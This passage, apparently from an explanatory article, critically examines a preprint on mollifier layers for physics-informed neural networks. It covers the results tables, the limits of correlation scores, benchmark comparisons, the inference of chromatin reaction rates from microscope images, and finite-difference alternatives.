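PINNsFormer uses attention, a mechanism that lets the output at one point depend on other points. Zhao, Ding and Prakash designed it in 2023 to follow how a solution develops in time, so it is not naturally suited to the two steady equations. Bhartari and colleagues ran the PINN and PirateNet with and without a mollifier layer, but ran PINNsFormer only without one because it takes a lot of computation.

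They describe the native and mollified pairs as direct ablation studies, meaning that the two networks in a pair differ in one component. The Langevin pair may also differ in how λ is estimated. They credit the better result there to the mollified PINN together with their parameter estimation scheme, which solves the equation for λ. If they scored the native PINN on its own output λ̂ and the mollified one on the λ from this scheme, part of the gap comes from the scheme.

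The settings may also have worsened the native networks' results. The team tuned PirateNet and PINNsFormer by varying their depth, and the total loss is a plain sum of the data loss and the PDE loss. On a plate whose temperature peaks at 1 and whose Laplacian there is about −19.7, a 1 per cent error in each adds 0.0001 to the data loss and, if λ is 1, about 0.04 to the PDE loss. The error in the Laplacian therefore counts almost 400 times as much as the error in temperature. People who train PINNs often adjust this balance, but the team reports no such adjustment.

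### How the scores work

All the accuracy scores are correlation coefficients:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (X_i-\bar X)(Y_i-\bar Y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (X_i-\bar X)^2\,\sum_i (Y_i-\bar Y)^2}} .$$

*X* is the true value, *Y* is the estimate, and the bars denote averages. The score is 1 if the estimates lie on a rising straight line when plotted against the true values, and 0 if there is no linear relation.

Correlation is 1 whenever the estimates plotted against the true values lie on a rising straight line, whatever its slope or intercept. For true diffusivities of 1, 2 and 3, estimates of 10, 10.1 and 10.2 have a correlation of 1. So does a Laplacian that is twice its true value everywhere, and so does the diffusivity calculated from it, which is half the true value. According to the preprint, native PINNs often get the magnitude of the Laplacian wrong, and correlation cannot measure that error.

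The results table lists mean, temporal or spatial, and Laplacian correlations. According to the appendix, the team ran each problem several times, took the mean and variance of the estimated parameter in each run, and correlated them with the true values. The appendix does not use "temporal" or "spatial" for any score, so those terms could refer to the correlation of the variances or to a point-by-point comparison of λ. The difference matters because a map of λ flipped left to right has the right mean and variance but puts every feature in the wrong place.

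### Results

The preprint of May 2025 gives these results, with "+M" marking a network with a mollifier layer:

| Equation | Measure | PINN | PINN+M | PirateNet | PirateNet+M | PINNsFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langevin | Time (s) | 2,138 | 1,615 | 2,414 | 1,473 | 6,507 |
| | Memory (GB) | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| | Mean correlation | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| | Temporal correlation | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
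| Heat | Time (s) | 2,294 | 1,582 | 4,737 | 2,948 | 10,200 |
| | Memory (GB) | 1.20 | 0.24 | 1.15 | 0.11 | 0.8 |
| | Mean correlation | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.73 |
| | Spatial correlation | 0.21 | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| | Laplacian correlation | 0.16 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Reaction–diffusion | Time (s) | 3,386 | 335 | 817 | 125 | 34,487 |
| | Memory (GB) | 2.75 | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 1.90 |
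| | Mean correlation | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| | Spatial correlation | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| | Laplacian correlation | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.01 |

The mollifier layer did best on the reaction–diffusion equation. It cut the PINN's training time from 56 minutes to under 6 and raised the spatial correlation from 0.17 to 0.84. If that correlation was calculated point by point, a linear fit to the estimate explains 71 per cent of the variation in the true reaction rate, up from 3 per cent. The mollified PirateNet was faster and more accurate than the mollified PINN.

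None of the scores directly measures a fourth derivative. The Laplacian in the table seems to be that of φ<sub>d</sub>, the difference between tightly and loosely packed DNA, which takes only second derivatives. A network can also get part of the reaction rate right without good derivatives. PINNsFormer's Laplacian was almost uncorrelated with the true one (0.01), yet the spatial correlation for its reaction rate was 0.47. Where the diffusion term is zero, the rate is the ratio of tight to loose DNA, so the team could have scored that ratio as a baseline to show how much of the 0.84 depends on the derivatives.

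The heat equation has no such shortcut because its formula for λ divides by the Laplacian, so the spatial and Laplacian correlations are within 0.15 of each other for every network. Adding the layer to the PINN raised the spatial correlation from 0.21 to 0.99 and the Laplacian correlation from 0.16 to 0.99, the two largest accuracy gains in the table.

The same layer barely helped PirateNet on the plate. The network's mean and Laplacian scores improved a little, but its spatial correlation was still only 0.20. That accounts for 4 per cent of the variation, so the network essentially failed to find the diffusivity. The preprint does not explain why PirateNet scored 0.91 on the harder equation and 0.20 on the easier one. It may have fitted the temperature data badly, since the layer cannot produce the right curvature from a badly fitted surface, but the table has no temperature score to check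 this.

The native PirateNet's Laplacian correlation of 0.01 on a second-order equation is also odd, because Wang and colleagues report state-of-the-art accuracy for PirateNet on a range of benchmarks. Poor settings seem a likelier explanation than a general inability to compute second derivatives. If so, the native scores understate what the architecture can do.

### The Langevin results

Bhartari and colleagues kept the abstract's claim of improved parameter recovery across tasks in the journal version, but the Langevin scores do not support it. The mollified PINN was slightly worse than the native one on both correlations, and the mollified PirateNet was slightly better on one and slightly worse on the other. The table does not report the spread between runs, so these small differences could be due to chance.

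The mean correlation of 0.96 is better than it looks, because the true mean force is −1 in every run, apart from chance variation of about 0.1 at the highest noise level. If the score compares the means of different runs, an error of 2 or 3 per cent in the estimated mean is enough to lower it to 0.96.

According to the preprint's text, the native PINN failed to capture the variance of the force and the mollified versions followed it better, but the native PINN has the highest temporal correlation in the table, 0.99. Both can be true if the score compares variances across runs. For example, if a network recovered only a tenth of every fluctuation, its estimated variances would all be a hundredth of the true ones. That is a perfect linear relation, so the score would be 1 even though a plot of the estimated force would look almost flat.

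This equation is a weak test of the central idea. Its only derivative is a first derivative in time, so the native PINN needs no nested differentiation. The PINN also uses ReLU units here, which have a piecewise constant derivative, so the network's slope jumps. A mollifier layer averages over these jumps, so any advantage it had over this PINN could come from the choice of unit. A fairer comparison would use tanh in both versions.

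### How large the savings are

In their discussion, Bhartari and colleagues put the reduction in both memory and training time at 6 to 10 times. Dividing each native figure in the table by its mollified counterpart gives:

| Equation | PINN, time | PINN, memory | PirateNet, time | PirateNet, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langevin | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 7.0 |
| Heat | 1.5 | 5.0 | 1.6 | 10.5 |
| Reaction–diffusion | 10.1 | 12.0 | 6.5 | 4.0 |

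Seven of the twelve ratios are below 6. The stated range describes the time saved on the reaction–diffusion equation well, but on the other two equations training was at most 1.6 times as fast. Someone with a second-order problem can expect a modest gain in speed and a larger one in memory.

The times are hard to compare between equations. The mollified PirateNet took about 2.9 seconds for each pass through the heat data and 0.25 seconds for the reaction–diffusion data, with the same number of layers and the same batch size. The convolutions cannot explain this twelvefold difference, but the heat grid may have had more points. The preprint does not state the size of the plate, but if its sides had length 1, the grid spacing of 0.005 would give about 40,000 points, or 16 batches of 2,500. All the runs used Nvidia's Tesla K80, a graphics card from 2014, so the times would be much shorter on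 current hardware.

The memory figures have another problem. Higher-order derivatives and larger batches should both increase memory use, but the native PirateNet used 0.77 GB on the first-order equation with batches of 200 points and only 0.48 GB on the fourth-order equation with batches of 2,500. This may be because of how the team measured memory. The appendix names two PyTorch functions that return the memory held at the moment of the call, whereas PyTorch has separate functions for the peak. One of the two named functions counts only the data in active use, so a reading after a training step would miss the computational graph, which PyTorch has already released by then. If the team's code measured memory at different moments in different runs, that could also explain why a mollified PINN with both losses seemed to need less memory than a native PINN with the data loss alone.

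### Noise in the parameter and noise in the data

The team added random noise to the hidden parameters, the force and the reaction rate, before simulating the equations. The preprint does not mention adding measurement error to the resulting fields. Smoothing is useful mainly against measurement error, so the synthetic tests leave out the case where a mollifier layer should help most.

Measurement error makes the task much harder, as the Langevin equation shows. On a grid with a spacing of 0.01, a fluctuation of 1 in the force changes the velocity by about 0.01 from one point to the next. An independent error of 0.01 in each reading would cause an error of 0.01 × √2 / 0.01, or about 1.4, in the slope between neighbouring readings, which is larger than the strongest force noise in the tests. A kernel wide enough to suppress the measurement error would also remove most of the fluctuations the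 network is supposed to recover.

With exact readings at every grid point, the problem is easy without a network. If the simulation advanced the velocity in small steps according to

$$u_{j+1}=u_j+h\,(u_j+\lambda_j),$$

then rearranging gives λ<sub>*j*</sub> = (*u*<sub>*j*+1</sub> − *u*<sub>*j*</sub>)/*h* − *u*<sub>*j*</sub>, which recovers every fluctuation of the force up to rounding. For the heat equation, the standard five-point formula adds the four neighbours of a point, subtracts four times the value at the point itself and divides by *h*². On a plate with the temperature sin(π*x*) sin(π*y*) and a spacing of 0.005, this Laplacian is off by 0.002 per cent. Dividing the heat supply by it would take a fraction of a second and should match or beat the mollified PINN's score of 0.99, which took 26 minutes.

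The preprint's main table does not compare the networks with a finite-difference calculation or a classical solver. The results therefore show that a mollifier layer can greatly improve a neural network on dense data, but not that a neural network is needed for such data.

A neural network would be easier to justify with sparse data. The team describes a later check with measurements at a tenth of the grid points, but the table has no separate scores for it. In two dimensions, those readings would be about 3.2 grid steps apart on average, so variation with a wavelength shorter than about 6 steps would be largely invisible in the data. A high score in that test would show that the network fills gaps well when the hidden parameter is smooth, but it would be little evidence that the network can recover a rapidly varying one.

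TMLR hosts its review process on OpenReview, a public website. Readers can look there to see whether the reviewers asked for tests with measurement noise, scale-sensitive error measures or a classical baseline, and how the team responded. Peer review may also have changed some of the preprint's numbers.

### A public benchmark

A shared set of test problems would remove some of these doubts. *PDEInvBench* (Goel, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026) provides one, with simulations of five systems: two kinds of two-dimensional fluid flow, shallow-water waves, a reaction–diffusion system with two chemicals, and Darcy flow, which describes fluid seeping through a porous material. The paper compares networks that train on many simulations and then estimate the parameter of a new one. A mollified PINN trains from scratch on each case, but it could be tested on the same simulations.

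The main score in the benchmark is the relative error, the size of the error divided by the size of the true parameter. An estimate that is double the true value everywhere has a relative error of 100 per cent, although its correlation with a varying parameter is still 1. Goel and colleagues also trained every model from three random starting points and reported the spread. For one of the fluid systems, they fed the estimated viscosity back into a simulator and compared the resulting flow with the original. A similar check on the plate would solve the forward problem with the estimated diffusivity and test whether the temperatures match.

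Darcy flow would be a particularly useful test for mollifier layers. Its equation,

$$-\nabla\cdot(a\nabla u)=1,$$

includes the term for the slope of the hidden parameter *a* that the preprint's heat equation leaves out. In the benchmark, *a* is a map that takes the value 3 or 12 at each point. The flow across a border between the two materials has to be the same on both sides, so the slope of *u* perpendicular to the border changes by a factor of four. A smoothed field cannot have such a kink. With a seven-point kernel, the layer would blur each border over about six grid steps, and the PDE loss would be wrong in that strip.

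Two of the networks in the benchmark reached a relative error of about 0.06 per cent on Darcy flow, but their task was easier because Goel and colleagues had them sort each point into one of two known materials. A mollified PINN that was not given the two materials' values would also have to find them.

The benchmark also includes damaged data. One test replaces between 20 and 75 per cent of the values with extreme ones, and another removes fine detail, as a low-resolution instrument would. A third deletes random grid lines, which makes the spacing uneven, so the kernel weights would have to vary from place to place. Giving the networks derivatives of the data as input generally improved their accuracy on clean data, but networks without this input coped better with damaged data. Goel and colleagues calculated those derivatives without a mollifier, so a useful test would be whether smoothed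 derivatives keep the benefit when the data are noisy.

Goel and colleagues ran three standard classical optimisers from ten starting values each, and all three did worse than a neural network on every system tested. For the viscosity of an unforced fluid, the classical error was about 510 per cent and the network's was 2 per cent. For the shallow-water waves, the best optimiser's error was 9 per cent and the network's was 3 per cent.

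In some cases the optimisers don't seem to be at fault. For the reaction–diffusion system, all ten starting values led to nearly the same wrong answer, so the optimiser probably found the minimum, but the minimum was in the wrong place. If the optimisers minimised the PDE residual, as seems likely, the cause could be errors in its finite-difference derivatives, which can be inaccurate because the stored frames are some distance apart in time and space. A mollifier layer might estimate the derivatives better, or it might have the same trouble, because it also works on a grid.

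*PDEInvBench* would leave some questions about the layer open. Except in Darcy flow, its hidden parameters are single numbers, which are much easier to determine than maps. Its highest derivative is the third, in the equation for shallow-water waves, so it has no counterpart to the fourth-order model, where the layer's savings were largest.

### Weather and fluid flow

Penn Engineering lists weather forecasting and fluid mechanics among the fields that could benefit from mollifier layers. Bhartari and colleagues also mention weather models with kilometre-scale detail and simulations of how tissues take shape, but they did not test the method in any of these areas.

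The results for the three equations do not transfer easily to weather. The basic equations of fluid flow contain at most second derivatives, and on the preprint's second-order equation the layer made training only about one and a half times as fast. A weather model is also far larger. The Earth's surface covers about 510 million square kilometres, so a single level of the atmosphere at one-kilometre resolution has some 200,000 times as many grid points as a batch of 2,500. The mollifier layer would reduce the memory needed for the derivatives, but the network would still have to represent the whole field. The two-dimensional flows in *PDEInvBench*, with 64 by 64 points per frame and one unknown viscosity, would be a more realistic first test.

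## Reaction rates from images of DNA in the nucleus

The only real measurements in the preprint are microscope images of human cell nuclei. Bhartari and colleagues used a PINN with a mollifier layer to infer λ from these images. In this model, λ is the rate at which loosely packed DNA becomes tightly packed, divided by the rate of the reverse reaction.

### Chromatin and its chemical marks

DNA in the nucleus winds around proteins called histones to form chromatin. Euchromatin is loosely packed, so the molecules that read genes can reach the DNA. Heterochromatin is compact, and most genes in it are silent. It forms small domains. *Architecture and regulation of nanoscale chromatin domains* (Vinayak, Lakadamyali and Shenoy, 2026) gives their typical radius as 50 to 200 nanometres.

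Chemical marks on the histones help determine the state. These marks are epigenetic, meaning they affect gene activity without changing the DNA sequence. Positions 9 and 27 on one of the histones can each carry either an acetyl group, typical of euchromatin, or three methyl groups, typical of heterochromatin. To turn euchromatin into heterochromatin, one enzyme removes the acetyl group and another adds the methyl groups. Two other enzymes do the reverse.

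*Polymer model integrates imaging and sequencing to reveal how nanoscale heterochromatin domains* (Vinayak, Basir and colleagues, 2025) treats each pair of steps as one reaction. The conversion to heterochromatin is called "methylation" and the conversion to euchromatin "acetylation". The preprint's λ is the ratio of the rates of these two reactions, so it combines the activity of at least four kinds of enzyme.

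### The model

The equation comes from *Active transcription and epigenetic reactions synergistically regulate meso-scale genomic organization* (Kant, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the same laboratory. At each point, heterochromatin, euchromatin and the watery nucleoplasm take up fractions φ<sub>h</sub>, φ<sub>e</sub> and φ<sub>n</sub> of the space. These fractions sum to one, so two numbers are enough to describe the mixture. The model uses φ<sub>n</sub> and the difference φ<sub>d</sub> = φ<sub>h</sub> − φ<sub>e</sub>.

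Away from the edge of the nucleus, each mixture has the energy

$$F=\phi_e^2+\phi_h^2(\phi_m-\phi_h)^2+\frac{\delta^2}{2}\left(|\nabla\phi_n|^2+|\nabla\phi_d|^2\right) .$$

The second term is zero when φ<sub>h</sub> is 0 or its maximum, φ<sub>m</sub>, and positive in between. Chromatin therefore tends to separate into regions with almost no heterochromatin and regions full of it. The last term, the interfacial energy, penalises steep changes in φ<sub>h</sub>, so the boundary between two regions is a gradual transition whose width depends on δ.

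The chemical potential μ<sub>d</sub> is the change in total energy per unit of φ<sub>d</sub> added at a point. Adding 0.02 to φ<sub>d</sub> while φ<sub>n</sub> stays fixed raises φ<sub>h</sub> by 0.01 and lowers φ<sub>e</sub> by 0.01. The first two terms of the energy then contribute half their derivative with respect to φ<sub>h</sub> minus half their derivative with respect to φ<sub>e</sub>. Raising φ<sub>d</sub> at one point also changes its slope nearby, which contributes −δ²∇²φ<sub>d</sub>. The formula for μ<sub>d</sub> given earlier is the sum of these contributions.

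Marks spread from places where μ<sub>d</sub> is high to places where it is low, and this changes φ<sub>d</sub> at the rate ∇²μ<sub>d</sub>. Since μ<sub>d</sub> already contains a Laplacian, the equation is fourth-order. The marks need not physically travel, because an enzyme's action on one stretch of chromatin depends on the marks nearby, which Kant and colleagues argue has the same effect as diffusion.

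Diffusion alone would merge all the heterochromatin into one large cluster. Acetylation prevents this by converting heterochromatin inside each domain back into euchromatin, and a domain stops growing when the loss balances the inflow. Vinayak and colleagues give the resulting radius as

$$R\propto\sqrt{\frac{D}{\Gamma_{ac}}\cdot\frac{\Gamma_{me}}{\Gamma_{me}+\Gamma_{ac}}},$$

where *D* is the diffusion rate of the marks, and Γ<sub>me</sub> and Γ<sub>ac</sub> are the rates of methylation and acetylation.

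### From points of light to volume fractions

An ordinary light microscope blurs details smaller than about 250 nanometres, so it cannot separate most of these domains. Stochastic optical reconstruction microscopy (STORM) uses fluorescent labels that switch on and off at random. Only a few labels glow in any one frame, so software can locate the centre of each spot. Combining thousands of frames gives a map of points with a resolution of about 20 to 30 nanometres. Cells have to be chemically preserved first, so the images show each nucleus at only one moment.

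Bhartari and colleagues process the images as follows.

1. They cut out a square region of 1.5 by 1.5 micrometres.
2. They turn its points into a smooth density, *z*, on a regular grid.
3. They convert the density at each grid point into the three volume fractions.
4. They train a mollified PINN to fit the result and infer λ from the steady-state equation.

The density is a weighted average of the pixels around each grid point:

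$$z=\frac{\sum_i w_i z_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i\propto e^{-d_i^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

Here *d<sub>i</sub>* is the distance to pixel *i*, and *z<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the pixel contains a detection and 0 otherwise. The average must include empty pixels, because an average over detections alone would be 1 everywhere.

This smoothing happens before the mollifier layer applies its own. It multiplies the amplitude of a wave of wavelength *L* by exp(−2π²σ²/*L*²). If domains repeat every 200 nanometres, a σ of 30 nanometres keeps 64 per cent of their contrast, and a σ of 50 nanometres keeps 29 per cent. The preprint's appendix on image processing gives no value for σ. A network can compensate for the amplitude lost in the mollifier layer, but not for this earlier loss, because its data is the already smoothed image.

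For the conversion, the preprint of May 2025 prints

$$\phi_h=\sqrt{\frac{6z}{7}},\qquad \phi_n=\left(\frac{z-0.7}{0.7}\right)^2\frac{6}{7\times0.7}+0.2,\qquad \phi_e=1-\phi_h-\phi_n .$$

These formulas give a negative amount of euchromatin at most densities. The factor 6/(7 × 0.7) is about 1.22. If the 0.7 belongs in the numerator, the factor is 0.6 and the problem disappears for densities up to about 0.74:

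| Density *z* | φ<sub>h</sub> | φ<sub>n</sub>, as printed | φ<sub>e</sub>, as printed | φ<sub>n</sub>, factor 0.6 | φ<sub>e</sub>, factor 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.42 | −0.42 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.82 | −0.24 | 0.51 | 0.08 |
| 0.4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | −0.01 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| 0.7 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

A misprint is therefore the most likely explanation, and the team's code may well use the smaller factor. Anyone who reuses the pipeline should check the formula against the code and the journal version.

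Both versions have a more basic limitation. The image records how much chromatin is present but not which marks it carries, and the formulas derive both φ<sub>h</sub> and φ<sub>e</sub> from that density. Without diffusion, λ is φ<sub>h</sub>/φ<sub>e</sub>, so it depends only on the density. With the factor 0.6, it is 5.2 at a density of 0.2, 10 at 0.6 and 30 at 0.7. The diffusion term adds only a dependence on the derivatives of the same density.

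### What the team inferred

The preprint shows the mean and variance of λ for regions from human nuclei. Its text gives neither numerical rates nor the number of nuclei or regions analysed, and it does not compare groups of cells, such as healthy and diseased ones. The preprint demonstrates that the method runs on real images, but there is no biological finding to assess yet.

Bhartari and colleagues write that the network recovered the mean and variance "with high fidelity", in line with the true domain structure and noise. Nobody knows the true λ in these nuclei, so this claim rests on the synthetic tests, where the mollified PINN's spatial correlation was 0.84. The data in those tests came from the same equation that the network had to satisfy, so the tests cannot show whether the equation suits a real nucleus. A low PDE loss on the images would not show this either, because the network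 can vary λ from point to point to make the equation balance.

The model does allow one stricter check. The nucleoplasm has its own chemical potential,

$$\mu_n=-\phi_e-\phi_h(\phi_m-\phi_h)(\phi_m-2\phi_h)-\delta^2\nabla^2\phi_n ,$$

and in a steady state ∇²μ<sub>n</sub> must be zero. This equation does not contain λ, so no choice of λ can hide a failure. The team could compute ∇²μ<sub>n</sub> from the images with the same kernels. According to the preprint, its networks minimise only the residual of the equation for φ<sub>d</sub>.

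### Why a snapshot cannot give a speed

Penn Engineering describes the inferred rates as "how quickly those gene-regulating chemical changes happen". The steady-state equation cannot provide that. In ordinary units, the model is

$$\frac{\partial\phi_d}{\partial t}=D\,\nabla^2\mu_d+2(\Gamma_{me}\phi_e-\Gamma_{ac}\phi_h).$$

In a steady state the left side of the equation is zero, so the same image still satisfies it when *D*, Γ<sub>me</sub> and Γ<sub>ac</sub> are all multiplied by 100. A nucleus whose marks turn over in minutes can therefore look identical to one whose marks take hours. Kant and colleagues handle this by measuring time in units of 1/Γ<sub>ac</sub>, which sets the acetylation rate to 1 and expresses the methylation rate as a ratio to it.

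Even the ratio depends on an assumed length scale. The model's unit of length is √(*D*/Γ<sub>ac</sub>), roughly the distance that marks spread before acetylation removes them. To calculate ∇²μ<sub>d</sub> from an image, the user has to choose a value for this unit in nanometres. Doubling that value quadruples every second derivative and, for a fixed δ, makes the fourth-order term 16 times as large. The preprint's account of the image processing does not give the value used. Setting acetylation to 1 everywhere also means that a region with unusually slow acetylation will appear to have fast methylation.

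Processes that the equation leaves out also distort λ. In the full model of Kant and colleagues, transcription (the copying of genes into RNA) pulls loops of DNA out of heterochromatin at the edges of domains. This adds a term −2Γ<sub>a</sub>*g*φ<sub>h</sub> to the right side of the rescaled equation, where Γ<sub>a</sub> is the rate of the process and *g* is close to 1 at the edges and small elsewhere. If a user fits the preprint's shorter equation to such a nucleus, the estimate is

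$$\lambda_{\text{inferred}}=\lambda-\Gamma_a\,g\,\frac{\phi_h}{\phi_e}.$$

The map would show reduced methylation around every domain, even if the true λ were uniform. This effect could be large. In STORM images of HeLa cells, a widely used cancer cell line, Kant and colleagues found that the average domain radius was 61 per cent larger in cells treated with a drug that blocks transcription.

A nucleus that is still changing causes a similar error. In rescaled units, the inferred λ is too low by (∂φ<sub>d</sub>/∂*t*)/2φ<sub>e</sub>. For example, if φ<sub>d</sub> is rising by 0.1 per unit of time where φ<sub>e</sub> is 0.25, the estimate is 0.2 too low.

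### Experiments that bear on the rates

The forward model has some experimental support. Kant and colleagues chose the strength of the transcription term to match the growth of domains in the interior of HeLa nuclei. With no further adjustment, the model predicted that the heterochromatin lining the edge of the nucleus would thicken by 37 per cent, and the measured increase was 30 per cent.

The prediction was less accurate in a second test, on cells lacking WAPL, a protein that limits the formation of DNA loops. The article's text gives a predicted thinning at the edge of 51 per cent and a measured thinning of about 20 per cent, but its figure caption gives 18 per cent predicted and 57 per cent measured. In both versions, the prediction is off by more than a factor of two.

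Vinayak and colleagues tested a related model that represents chromatin as a string of beads. They treated melanoma cells for two hours with trichostatin A, a drug that blocks the removal of acetyl groups. The average domain radius fell by 8 per cent in two replicates of about five cells each, and by 11 per cent in the simulation. They also reanalysed stem cells treated with an inhibitor of EZH2, an enzyme that adds methyl groups. Domains in those cells were 18 per cent smaller, compared with 15 per cent in the simulation. The changes went in the expected direction, but the team set the reaction rates in these simulations rather than inferring them from the images.

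The melanoma experiment also suggests how large an error the steady-state assumption could cause. In one of their simulations of increased acetylation, Vinayak and colleagues lowered the ratio of methylation to acetylation from about 0.45 to 0.2. If the methylation rate stayed the same, acetylation became 125 per cent faster, and the formula for the radius implies that domains would eventually shrink by about half. If the 11 per cent reduction came from a change of that size, the domains were still far from their final size after two hours. Someone who assumed a steady state and used the same formula would infer that acetylation had sped up by only 15 per cent, instead of 125 per cent.

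Another paper by the laboratory comes closest to testing inferred rates. In *Revealing the biophysics of lamina-associated domain formation by integrating theoretical modeling*, Dhankhar, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured domain sizes in STORM images and converted them into a distribution of methylation rates with a formula like the one above, which needs no neural network or fourth derivatives. They inferred a higher methylation rate in cells from patients with tendinosis, a degenerative tendon disease, than in cells from healthy donors.

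That is a biologically interesting comparison, but the method is sensitive to errors in size. If the true ratio of methylation to acetylation is 1, overestimating the radius by 10 per cent gives a ratio of 1.5. In their 2026 review, Vinayak and colleagues caution that measured domain sizes depend on how researchers preserve and label the cells and reconstruct the images. Such errors matter less when researchers process both groups of cells the same way.

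Running the mollified PINN on the images that Dhankhar and colleagues used would show whether the two methods agree. Agreement would not prove either right, because both start from the same density and similar assumptions. For example, an EZH2 inhibitor loosens chromatin, and the preprint's conversion turns lower density into a lower λ almost automatically. For a better test, researchers could label the acetyl and methyl marks with antibodies, image them with STORM, and check whether λ predicts their pattern better than density alone does. To obtain a speed, they would also need measurements over time, such as images of cells preserved at several intervals after a drug treatment.

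### The hope for therapies

Vinayak told Penn Engineering that tracking these rates through ageing, cancer or development could lead to new therapies. He argued that if the rates control how chromatin is organised and what a cell becomes, altering them "could redirect cells to desired states". The preprint contains no experiments testing whether the rates have this control or whether altering them would redirect cells.

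Trichostatin A and the EZH2 inhibitor both alter the reaction rates, and in 2006 US regulators approved a drug of the same class as trichostatin A for a type of lymphoma. A reliable map of λ might help researchers choose among such drugs or measure their effects. But λ combines the effects of several enzymes, so researchers could not tell from a high value which one to block.

Controlling the effects of changing the reaction rates is harder. Two hours of treatment with trichostatin A made 423 genes in the melanoma cells significantly more active and 124 less active. Genes involved in cell migration and in signalling pathways linked to the spread of cancer were prominent among them. Vinayak and colleagues conclude that the drug altered the cells' potential to spread, so there is reason to be cautious about changing the rates throughout a nucleus.

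Their simulations also suggest that such changes can outlast the treatment. They raised acetylation for about five hours and then raised methylation for another five. Some stretches of chromatin regained their original marks, but others, mostly near the edges of domains, did not.

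## Other ways to compute the derivatives

A network's derivatives can also come from differences between nearby outputs, from a Fourier transform, or from rules that carry them forward through the layers. Integrating the equation can remove the need for some derivatives. All these methods avoid nested automatic differentiation, but Bhartari and colleagues compare their layer only with networks that use it.

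### Finite differences

A finite difference estimates a derivative from the network's output at a few neighbouring points. For a second derivative with step ε, the usual formula is

$$f''(x)\approx\frac{f(x+\varepsilon)-2f(x)+f(x-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

For the network 3 tanh(2*x*) at *x* = 0.5, a finite-difference step of 0.1 gives a second derivative of −7.65, close to the exact −7.68. A smaller step is more accurate until rounding error outweighs the gain. With a step of 0.0001, the numerator should be about −7.7 × 10⁻⁸, but single-precision numbers near the network's output of 2.3 are 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ apart, so the formula can return only zero or values of magnitude about 24 or more.

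Mikulski and Uhl model the error in a derivative of order *k* as

$$E\approx a\,\varepsilon^2+b\,\frac{\varepsilon_m}{\varepsilon^k},$$

where ε<sub>*m*</sub> is the gap between 1 and the next number the computer can store. The best step is proportional to ε<sub>*m*</sub><sup>1/(*k*+2)</sup>, which for a fourth derivative is about 0.07 in single precision and 0.0025 in double. The constant in front depends on the shape of the network's function, which changes during training. They therefore recalibrate every 4,000 training steps by trying a range of step sizes and keeping the one that agrees best with automatic differentiation on a sample of points.

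They trained otherwise identical networks with each method, 26 times on the second-order problems and 10 times on the plate. In each pair of numbers below, automatic differentiation comes first and finite differences second.

| Problem | Highest derivative | Error (%) | Time (min) | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady heat, plate with holes | second | 1.41 / 1.40 | 3.3 / 2.1 | 0.27 / 0.17 |
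| Heat exchanger over time | second | 2.56 / 2.66 | 9.0 / 9.3 | 0.63 / 0.54 |
| Burgers' equation (a steepening wave) | second | 0.52 / 0.62 | 2.9 / 2.4 | 0.21 / 0.18 |
| Bending plate, double precision | fourth | 0.048 / 0.048 | 133 / 44 | 4.51 / 0.82 |

The difference in accuracy is within the variation between runs. On the bending plate, the network trained three times as fast with finite differences and used 5.5 times less peak memory, even though the fourth-order formula needs the network's output at 13 points for each point checked.

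The threefold speedup depends on running both methods in double precision, which automatic differentiation does not need. In single precision, automatic differentiation took 25 minutes and had an error of 0.052 per cent. That was faster than finite differences in double precision and about as accurate, but it used 2.26 GB of memory, nearly three times as much. Finite differences in single precision took 3.5 minutes, but their error was 0.098 per cent.

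Mikulski and Uhl check the equation at random points, so they must also evaluate the network at each point's neighbours. On a regular grid, the neighbours' values are already available, and a finite difference becomes a convolution with a small table of weights. The fourth-order formula takes 13 multiplications per grid point, compared with 49 for a 7 by 7 mollifier kernel, and stores one extra number per grid point. On the preprint's grids, finite differences should therefore save about as much time and memory as a mollifier layer. The most important comparison missing from the preprint is between these two methods.

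Bhartari and colleagues write that finite differences save memory but lose accuracy at high orders and do badly at high resolution. Both problems occur when the step has to equal the grid spacing. A rounding error of 6 × 10⁻⁸ in the central value changes the 13-point estimate by 0.19 at the 0.05 spacing the team used for the DNA model, and by about 1,900 at a spacing of 0.005.

On a coarse grid, the formula instead underestimates the derivatives of fine features. For a wave with ten grid points per wavelength, it returns 94 per cent of the fourth derivative. Training cannot recover the missing 6 per cent, because the data fix the height of the wave. A mollifier layer avoids this loss, apart from the error from summing over the grid, because the network can adjust its raw output to compensate for the smoothing.

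Chen and colleagues argued in 2025 that automatic differentiation also leads to better training than finite differences. Mikulski and Uhl summarise the argument in terms of the training problem's small singular values. Each corresponds to a combination of weights that barely affects the residual and that training adjusts slowly. Finite differences give a less favourable distribution of these values, so training may converge more slowly and end with a larger residual. Mikulski and Uhl saw no such disadvantage in their four problems, but they accept that it may depend on the equation, the network and the measure of success.

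A theoretical argument also favours finite differences. Suppose the equation is *u*′ = 0 with *u*(0) = 0, so the solution is zero everywhere. A smooth staircase function can be flat around each checked point and rise between them. With automatic differentiation, its PDE loss is zero however high it rises, because its slope is zero at every checked point. A finite difference between neighbouring checked points would detect the rise.

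Langer (2026) proves in *The Ill-Posed Foundations of Physics-Informed Neural Networks and Their Finite-Difference Variants* that, for sufficiently wide networks, both kinds of loss have infinitely many minimisers if they have any. With finite differences, though, every minimiser matches a minimiser of the ordinary discretised equation at the grid points, so the network adds extra freedom only between those points. The same reasoning should apply to a mollifier layer, which also uses only the network's values on a grid and links each value to its neighbours. Another way to protect against staircases is to draw new random points at every step, as Mikulski and Uhl do.

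Langer also used finite differences on an inverse problem in fluid flow with noisy data, which is closer to what mollifier layers are used for than the forward problems in the table are. The networks had ReLU units, whose kinks rule out second derivatives by automatic differentiation.

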